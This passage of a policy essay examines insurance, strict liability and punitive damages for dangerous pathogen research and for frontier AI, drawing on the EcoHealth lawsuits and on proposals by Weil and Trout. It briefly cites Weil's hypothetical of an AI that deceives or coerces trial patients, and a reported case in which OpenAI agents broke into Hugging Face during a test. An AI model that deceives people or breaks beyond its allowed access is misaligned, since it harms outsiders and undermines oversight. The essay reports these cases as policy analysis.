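LASST feared that later courts would read the decision as protecting all research, however dangerous. With Lipsitch and two other experts, Alina Chan and Filippa Lentzos, it prepared a friend-of-the-court brief. In it, they argued that accidents are more common than the judge assumed and that the dangers of some pathogen research almost certainly outweigh its benefits. They asked the appeals court only to leave room for strict liability in future cases, not to accept the theory that covid-19 came from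 a laboratory. LASST favours strict liability for work on potential pandemic pathogens at an inappropriate level of containment. The insurance plan is broader because it also needs well-run laboratories to pay when their precautions fail.

The appeals court refused to accept the brief in March 2025 and gave no reasons (Appellate Division, Second Department, *McKinniss v Ecohealth Alliance, Inc*, 2025). It is unclear how the appeal ended, but plaintiffs in two similar suits against EcoHealth lost their appeals that September.

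In *Heath v. EcoHealth Alliance* (2025), the Second Circuit did have a brief from LASST, but it still rejected strict liability because the complaint showed only that EcoHealth had funded coronavirus research in general. The judges also cited the value of biomedical research and said that reasonable care could remove the risk, much as the McKinniss trial court had. Their order sets no binding precedent. In *Golden v. EcoHealth Alliance, Inc.* (FindLaw), a New York state appeals court held that "mere funding" of a laboratory the defendants did not control was not abnormally dangerous. The state's highest court, the New York Court of Appeals, declined to hear a further appeal in May 2026 (*Golden v EcoHealth Alliance Inc*, 2026).

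All of these plaintiffs sued a funder over another institution's alleged accident, so the rulings do not settle what would happen to a laboratory sued over its own leak. They do show that a legislature would have to write strict liability into the insurance law and decide whether funders share it. Otherwise an American funder could pay for dangerous work abroad and owe nothing, while victims would have to pursue a foreign laboratory. A funder could partly solve this problem by requiring every laboratory it supports, including foreign ones, to carry insurance.

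The plaintiffs in Golden also claimed for public nuisance, which requires an injury different in kind from everyone else's. The court held that people infected by a new virus all suffer the same kind of injury, so the claim failed. Under that rule, a harm can be so widespread that no victim can sue over it. A statute for pandemic risk would therefore have to give victims a separate right to sue.

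Strict liability also does not remove the need to prove causation, so victims would still have to show where the virus came from. The Golden court declined to take a position on the origin of covid-19, or even to note formally that experts disagree about it, because the question was too complex to address without expert evidence. If victims could prove the source of only one leak in three, the expected payout would fall by two-thirds, before any cap is applied. A law could improve victims' chances of proving the source by requiring laboratories to deposit samples and genetic sequences of their strains with an independent body, for comparison after an outbreak.

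Farquhar and colleagues cite evidence that liability has improved safety in workplaces, medicine and other fields. In *How Does and Should Tort Liability Affect High-Consequence Life Sciences Research?* (2026), a study for the policy institute RAND, Anderson, Epstein and colleagues describe knowledge about dangerous biology as limited, both on the incentives that liability creates and on whether they change behaviour. The plan's assumption that liability would make laboratories safer therefore rests mostly on theory and on experience with smaller, more frequent accidents.

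### How laboratories and insurers might respond

Farquhar and colleagues rely on a large deductible to limit moral hazard, and that should work for ordinary accidents. But a $50 million deductible adds only $50 to the laboratory's expected loss from a one-in-a-million pandemic. Precautions against the worst accidents would therefore have to come from the insurer's inspections and conditions, but a low cap gives the insurer little reason to spend money on them.

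Laboratories might also hide accidents. Protecting them from higher premiums after a report removes one motive, but a laboratory that had released a dangerous virus would also worry about its reputation, its licence and possible prosecution. Insurance could help a little, since the laboratory would owe only its deductible and the insurer could refuse to reimburse it if it delayed reporting. The insurer should still have to pay the victims, who had no control over when the laboratory reported.

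An insurer facing a claim for billions of dollars would have reason to dispute that an outbreak came from a laboratory. It could hire experts, fight for years in court and lobby against an inquiry. If the claim could bankrupt the insurer, other companies and governments that depended on it might also prefer a natural explanation. Laboratories, funders and host governments already have reasons to deny a leak, and insurance would add a wealthy party to their side. Before an accident, however, the insurer wants to find weaknesses while they are still cheap to fix. A sensible law would give an independent investigator immediate access to the laboratory's records and give the insurer no control over the inquiry. The central charge avoids the dispute over payment because laboratories pay it whether or not an accident happens.

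Dangerous research could move to countries that don't price the risk. Farquhar and colleagues expect many scientists to stay because they want to work at leading laboratories, and they suggest that top journals could require proof of insurance before publishing certain papers. The desire to work at a leading laboratory is a reasonable argument for academic stars, but less so for a company choosing where to build. The journal rule would apply to scientists in any country who want to publish, but it takes effect after the experiment, when the accident risk has passed. It would deter only scientists who expected journals to enforce it, and journals have rarely refused papers on security grounds.

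### Would politics spoil the price?

A commenter on Cotton-Barratt's 2014 forum post doubted that governments would carry out the plan as designed. The commenter worried that officials might label unpopular research dangerous to suppress it, giving nuclear power, genetically modified organisms and research on racial differences as examples. Established institutions might also capture the regulator and get permission to carry too little insurance, while newcomers paid the full cost. And regulators might be too cautious, or unable to tell which work was risky.

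The commenter accepted Cotton-Barratt's reply that somebody would insure safe work cheaply, but noted that politicians might still invent harms to blame on researchers.

The reply depends on a competitive market, but Farquhar and colleagues acknowledged three years later that none was functioning. If no insurer will quote a price, requiring insurance bans even safe work. High prices from a few insurers would have a similar effect on small laboratories, which is what the commenter feared would result from regulatory capture. The government could offer cover when private insurers would not, but it would then have to set the price under the political pressure that insurance was meant to avoid.

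The same commenter asked why the law should compel insurance, since a university facing a liability of billions would surely insure voluntarily. Cotton-Barratt answered that losses could reach hundreds of billions of dollars, more than even institutions that normally insure themselves could pay. Another participant cited Harvard, whose endowment had lost about $10 billion around 2008, as a reason not to assume that rich universities manage extreme risks well. The first commenter objected that investors are paid to take market risk, so an investment loss is a poor comparison with an uninsured accident. That objection is right, but Cotton-Barratt's answer doesn't need the Harvard example, because the judgment-proof problem is enough to explain why a well-managed university might buy too little insurance.

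### What has happened since

The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a US non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, made the most direct attempt to develop the idea in biology. It planned a 2019 working group on insurance incentives and cited the Oxford proposal. At a meeting of experts in London in June 2018, private-sector representatives had raised concerns about the lack of international standards for assessing and reducing the risks of dual-use experiments. Without such standards, an insurer has no accepted list of precautions to require. The group was meant to bring researchers and insurers together to find the gaps and seek agreement.

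That work does not appear to have produced a market. In October 2026, NTI's *Rethinking Insurance and Legal Responsibility for AI-Enabled Biology* still argued that it was "past time" for biosecurity experts, insurers and lawyers to examine these questions together. It also described a newer difficulty. One company may supply the AI model used in a project, another the biological material, and a third may run the experiment, so no single party sees the whole risk. GovAI's *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance* more modestly recommends that insurers, funders and investors consider biosafety standards when they vet a project.

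US policy has relied on restricting or supervising experiments, without charging for the risk that remains. Lingenfelter (2026) notes in *One Risk Architecture, Not One Giant Rulebook* that, alongside the 2026 ban on funding some gain-of-function research, the federal government now requires stronger review and reporting for other high-risk work. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, announced a draft policy in its *Request for Comment* (2026) that would extend its biosafety rules from genetic engineering to all biohazards. The policy would also strengthen the committees that review such work inside each institution.

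The executive order of May 2025 that led to the funding ban does create one form of liability. It requires agencies to make compliance a condition of payment under the False Claims Act, a law against defrauding the government. An institution that falsely certified its compliance could have to repay up to three times the government's loss, and one that violated the order could lose federal funding for up to five years. This gives universities a strong financial reason to follow the rules. But the money would go to the government, not to people harmed by an escape, and a laboratory that followed every rule and still released a virus would owe nothing under the order. A laboratory funded entirely by private money would not face these penalties, although it could cause just as much damage.

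## Can the same idea be applied to AI development?

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues called their approach generalizable in 2016, and the basic problem also arises in artificial intelligence (AI). A company that trains a powerful model can harm people who have no say in the decision, and it doesn't budget for that risk. In 2017, Farquhar and colleagues added that insurance suits accidents better than misuse. AI poses both risks, because a model can cause harm on its own or help a criminal cause it.

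### Rich companies and shared models

The original plan dealt mainly with laboratories that depend on grants. Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general models, are few and much richer. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) estimated that any one company can buy at most about $20 billion of liability cover. A bill of that size would not bankrupt Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta or Amazon, but Trout thought it might bankrupt OpenAI or Anthropic. Those estimates are already out of date. Trout valued Anthropic at about $60 billion, while Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) reported that it could go public at more than $1 trillion. Developers can now pay for larger accidents than they could in 2025, but a $10 trillion catastrophe would still cost far more than they could pay.

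In the research plan, a committee of scientists decides whether a project is worth its full cost. An AI company would instead compare the price with its expected profit and with what it would lose if a rival got ahead. Trout guesses that Sam Altman and Elon Musk, who run OpenAI and xAI, would not behave much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents. But this guess concerns a fixed reserve, which costs the same however dangerous the next model is. A charge that rose with the danger would give them more reason to change course. Liability cannot easily address the harm done when competition from one developer pushes the leading companies to hurry. Courts could not sensibly make that developer pay for their accidents, as the law professor Gabriel Weil concedes in a post for the Institute for Law & AI.

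Insurers also need losses to be largely independent. Laboratories tend to have accidents one at a time, but thousands of customers may run the same AI model and encounter the same fault on the same day. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 customers, each with a 1% yearly chance of losing $10 million. The expected payout is $100 million a year. If the losses are independent, the total will almost never exceed $200 million. If a single fault hits every customer, the insurer has a 1% chance each year of paying $10 billion and otherwise pays nothing.

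An insurer has no reason to charge an AI developer for the risk of human extinction, or of a disaster that stops the courts from working, because no one could make a claim afterwards. Ordinary liability insurance therefore puts no price on the outcomes that worry people most.

### Charging for near misses

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil (2024) proposes combining strict liability, compulsory insurance and extra damages after accidents that could have been much worse. The extra damages would make companies pay for those worse outcomes when something smaller goes wrong.

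Without strict liability, victims must identify a reasonable precaution that would have prevented their injury. Weil's *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* (2024) explains that deciding not to build the system does not count as one under current law. Weil thinks courts could impose strict liability by treating the training of unpredictable AI systems as abnormally dangerous. The New York rulings on covid-19 suggest that many courts would refuse, so a statute would be a safer way to establish strict liability.

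The insurance requirement would grow with a model's dangerous capabilities, which the developer would predict before training and measure before release. A company could go ahead only once an insurer had sold it a policy, a condition meant to restrain executives who underestimate the danger. In the AXRP interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), Weil said that policies tend to stop at around $10 billion, although the paper had assumed that companies could insure up to $1 trillion. He would start with a low limit and raise it for any company that proved it could buy more cover. The extra damages would deal with everything above the limit.

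Suppose a flaw in a developer's models has a 1-in-10,000 chance each year of causing an uninsurable $10 trillion loss, so the expected damage is $1 billion a year. The same flaw also has a 1-in-100 chance each year of causing a small accident that victims can sue over. To make the developer expect to pay $1 billion a year, a court must award $100 billion in extra damages when the small accident happens.

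Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* (2024) gives a formula for each victim's share:

*S = N × (C<sub>P</sub> ÷ C<sub>T</sub>) × (E<sub>P</sub> ÷ E<sub>A</sub>)*

*S* is the extra award and *N* is the expected damage from losses too large to collect. *C<sub>P</sub>* is the victim's ordinary damages, and *C<sub>T</sub>* is the total collectable harm that the developer's conduct was expected to cause. *E<sub>P</sub>* measures how much precautions against this injury would also reduce the catastrophic risk. It would be 1 if halving the expected injury also halved that risk, and 0.2 if halving the injury cut the risk by only 10%. *E<sub>A</sub>* is the average of this measure across all collectable harms.

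The post is ambiguous about whether *C<sub>T</sub>* is the expected harm from the small accident or the harm it actually did, and the choice changes the award a hundredfold. If the accident has a 1% chance of happening and costs its one victim $50 million, the expected harm is $500,000. On the first reading, the victim's damages are therefore 100 times *C<sub>T</sub>*, and the formula gives an award of $100 billion. But Weil also writes that estimating *C<sub>T</sub>* means estimating how much harm the system has actually done, which would make *C<sub>T</sub>* $50 million and the award $1 billion. The company would then expect to pay $10 million a year for a risk worth $1 billion. Only the first reading makes the expected payment equal the risk, as Weil wants.

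On that reading, the size of the award depends on how common the near misses are.

| Yearly chance of the related small accident | Extra award needed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | $2 billion |
| 1 in 10 | $10 billion |
| 1 in 100 | $100 billion |
| 1 in 1,000 | $1 trillion |

With $10 billion of insurance and no other funds, the scheme charges the full price of the risk only if near misses happen at least once a decade on average. A very rich developer could perhaps pay the full price even if they happen only once a century.

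The idea works best when small accidents are fairly frequent and have the same cause as the feared catastrophe. Weil imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial and, when recruitment goes badly, deceives or coerces patients into taking part, some of whom fall ill and sue. A developer that prevented this kind of deception would probably also reduce the risk of something worse.

Weil's proposal fails when the first serious accident is the catastrophe. Weil accepts this, and also that the threat of damages won't deter executives who expect no near misses. A company might also suppress small accidents without making its models much safer. In theory this saves the company nothing, because the award rises as small accidents become less likely. Cutting their chance from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 raises the award to $1 trillion. But no company could pay that much, so in practice suppressing near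 misses would save it money.

There are legal obstacles too. Current US law allows punitive damages, which are added to the victim's compensation to punish the defendant, only for malice or recklessness. The Constitution also limits how far they can exceed the harm, and in the example they are 2,000 times the harm. Weil thinks legislation is the more likely route, although a statute would not remove the constitutional limit.

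Cristian Trout, who studies insurance for AI, doubts that the awards would make companies safer even if they were legal. He argues in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) that juries' estimates would vary so much that companies might prefer to spend the money on lawyers. Weil told AXRP that juries can be inaccurate as long as they aren't biased, since companies respond to what they expect to pay. That holds only if the company can pay the highest awards. If the correct award were $100 billion, and half of all juries awarded $200 billion while the rest awarded nothing, the average would be correct. But a company worth $100 billion would expect to lose only $50 billion, because it couldn't pay more than it was worth.

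### Insurers as inspectors

The usual model for compulsory AI insurance is car insurance. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* points out that American car insurers fund an institute that rates vehicle safety, and want accurate ratings because they pay the claims. But car insurers can learn from a huge number of past claims, while insurers of AI catastrophes have none.

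In a 2025 article, Trout examines when insurance makes an industry safer despite moral hazard. It does so only if the industry has a problem for insurers to correct, such as competitors neglecting safety or executives being too optimistic, and insurers have the means and motive to correct it. They are more likely to have both when liability is strict, the insurer specialises in the industry, and it covers a few large customers against disasters. Trout finds much less need for intervention in ordinary product failures, because customers already punish companies for them.

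Much of the evidence comes from nuclear power. After the Three Mile Island accident, American operators created an inspection body and a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. The mutual insures only members of the inspection body and uses that body's findings to set premiums. Trout credits this system with raising safety across the industry. An ordinary insurer was already covering operators against public claims when the accident happened, which Trout takes as a sign that mutuals work better. But the accident itself and the threat of tougher regulation may explain much of the improvement.

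Insurers have a mixed record on pricing. Two large cyberattacks in 2017 cost them about $3 billion, yet cyber claims that year came to only 32.4% of premiums. They were unprepared for terrorism before 2001 and for business closures during covid-19. Trout concludes that insurers cope fairly well with dangers they have recognised, even when the probabilities are uncertain. AI catastrophe only partly fits this description, because insurers know that it might happen but not how.

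In the article, Trout concludes that insurance could make frontier developers safer, but only under a carefully designed law. Requiring every AI business to carry about $100 million of general cover would achieve little, because insurers would exclude catastrophes if they could and the largest companies would insure themselves through their own subsidiaries. Trout would instead require a few leading developers to buy at least $2 billion of cover for named catastrophes, from a highly rated insurer that none of them owns alone. Insurers told Trout that they might offer a few hundred million dollars of cover for an annual premium of 6% to 10% of the limit. Trout expects the ordinary market to fail much above $500 million, so the government would encourage developers to form a mutual insurer and threaten to make insurers provide joint cover if the developers did not.

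This differs from the Oxford proposal. In the example with a $10 trillion catastrophe, a $2 billion policy has an expected payout of $200,000 a year, against $1 billion of expected damage. The premium would be much higher than $200,000, but hardly any of it would be for the catastrophe. The main benefit would be inspection by an insurer with its own money at stake, which depends on the insurer understanding the models. Trout reports an objection from the law scholars Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who expect insurers to struggle to compare different developers' technology. Trout replies that a premium based on a company's size would still discourage excessive activity, which is true, but it would discourage a careful developer as much as a careless one of the same size.

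Trout, Kvist and Dattani (2026) discuss the mutual in *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*, which appeared in the online publication Lawfare that September. Their mutual would enforce standards, review members' accidents and pool safety research. They argue that courts are slow and most lawsuits end in settlements drafted by lawyers, without an expert investigation of what went wrong. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells AI insurance and could gain from a larger market for it. Trout says the company did not fund the 2025 research.

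A mutual would give developers a reason to watch each other, and they have the expertise to do it. They would also share an interest in low premiums and lenient standards, so an outside regulator would have to check both. A mutual with five members, all building similar systems, would spread risk poorly. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) describes a related proposal to make developers jointly pay damages that one of them could not afford. Each would pay according to its riskiness, estimated from measures such as computing power and revenue. These measures are easy to check but are weak evidence of how careful a company is.

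### The government as paid insurer

Trout's 2024 paper proposes that the government sell compulsory insurance for losses that no private insurer could cover. Developers would pay a fee for each large training run, which Trout describes as a kind of tax on the risk. The fee is close to the central charge in the Oxford proposal.

An agency would estimate how bad each disaster would be, and a survey of experts, including the developers, would supply the probabilities. Each expert would give an estimate and predict what the others will say. To encourage honesty, the survey would pay a bonus for answers that turn out to be more common than the group predicted. For example, if the group expects 10% of its members to answer "1 in 1,000" and 30% do, those who gave that answer earn the bonus. Developers would still want to understate the risk, so the agency could ignore a company's own answers when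 it set that company's fee.

The survey could draw out what developers know without making them reveal their secrets. It cannot correct a mistake that most of the experts share, and the experts have no record of AI catastrophes to learn from. The recommended fee also depends on computing power, adjusted for improvements in algorithms. A fee based only on computing power would have the same fault that Trout finds in the old nuclear fees, which depended only on a plant's power output and so gave operators no reason to take more care once the plant was built.

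Several writers would combine private and public cover. Stetler's *Reinsuring AI* (2025) proposes compulsory private insurance, an industry pool for recurring smaller losses, and federal reinsurance for extreme ones. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) adds that a government promising to pay could demand security measures and premiums in return. Without such terms, the public could bear the losses while the companies keep the profits, a danger raised in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026).

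### The market and the law in late 2026

*Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) reported in January that some private insurers were starting to exclude AI risk from their policies, while start-ups offered to fill the gaps. In September, *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026), a paper for the Washington think tank CSIS, called for government measures to build a working market. Allen wants insurance to speed up the use of AI. The Oxford proposal was meant to slow down whatever was too dangerous to be worth the price of insuring it, so government measures that make cover cheap could defeat its purpose.

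Anthropic told prospective investors in October that a catastrophe could cause losses beyond insurers' capacity or expertise, according to *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (EconoTimes, 2026). Its prospectus also warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Companies list every risk they can think of in these documents, partly to protect themselves from shareholder lawsuits, so the warnings do not show how likely a catastrophe is. More concretely, Anthropic's insurance did not fully cover a $1.5 billion copyright settlement (Sellers, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*).

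The Trump administration has meanwhile embraced liability as an alternative to new rules. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House adviser David Sacks think existing law would work better. But few precedents show how careful a developer must be, or how to divide responsibility between the developer and the customer who runs the model. Relying on existing law also leaves out the strict liability and compulsory insurance that the Oxford plan depends on.

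No US law appears to require frontier developers to insure against catastrophe. Anthropic's draft bill would require testing and outside evaluation, and would let the government block a model that posed an imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or injuries or over $1 billion in damage. The terms described in *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (Ghaffary, 2026) include no duty to insure.

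Geistfeld (2026) argues in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* that strict liability could hurt the people it is meant to protect if it raises their cost of insuring against injury by more than the added safety is worth. This objection is strongest for ordinary injuries, which people's own health insurance often already covers, and weaker for catastrophes that no household could insure against.

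### A break-in during a test

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to the independent evaluator METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). California sued OpenAI in November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI* (2026).

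Much of the AI insurance market would not have priced this risk, because it insures against products failing customers, and this harm came from research and fell on an outsider. An insurance requirement that began when a company released a model would not have covered it. Trout's fee for training runs would have applied earlier, but a fee based on computing power does not reflect how well a company isolates the agents it is testing.

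The 2017 plan fits the case better because it prices the risk of each dangerous experiment. An insurer could have asked how OpenAI separated the agents from outside systems and who would notice if they got out. But charging for tests would make companies run fewer of them, and people learn that a model is dangerous by testing it. An insurer could avoid this by charging one premium for training and testing together, and raising it for a developer that skipped the tests.

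The break-in is also the kind of near miss that Weil's extra damages are designed for. But California alleges inadequate safeguards, which is a claim of carelessness, so even if the state wins, the court may not decide what a careful developer would owe.

### AI-enabled biology

AI development and dangerous research overlap when an experiment is designed with AI, which can involve the chain of model developer, biological supplier and laboratory that NTI described. Weil told AXRP that victims might be able to sue everyone in such a chain, but a court would have to ask separately whether each party's activity was abnormally dangerous.

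How much the victims recover would depend on the state's rule for dividing damages among the parties. Suppose a virus escapes and does $1 billion of damage, and the court assigns 70% of the responsibility to the laboratory, 20% to the model's developer and 10% to the supplier. The laboratory has only $100 million. In states where each party owes only its own share, the victims receive $400 million. In most states they can claim the full $1 billion from any one party, and they would choose the developer. The developer could then recover little from the laboratory.

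The second rule gives the developer a strong reason to check which laboratories use its model, but it lets a laboratory with little money leave most of the bill to someone else. Compulsory insurance for the laboratory would fix that, up to the policy's limit. It would also put the main price on the laboratory, where someone can inspect the containment and stop the experiment. The laboratory's insurer would need to know what the model contributed, so the law would have to make the developer and the supplier disclose it.

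This would still not cover people who use a model to make a weapon and never buy insurance. Developers' policies would probably exclude biological attacks unless the law forbade that exclusion, so the central charge would again apply to misuse.
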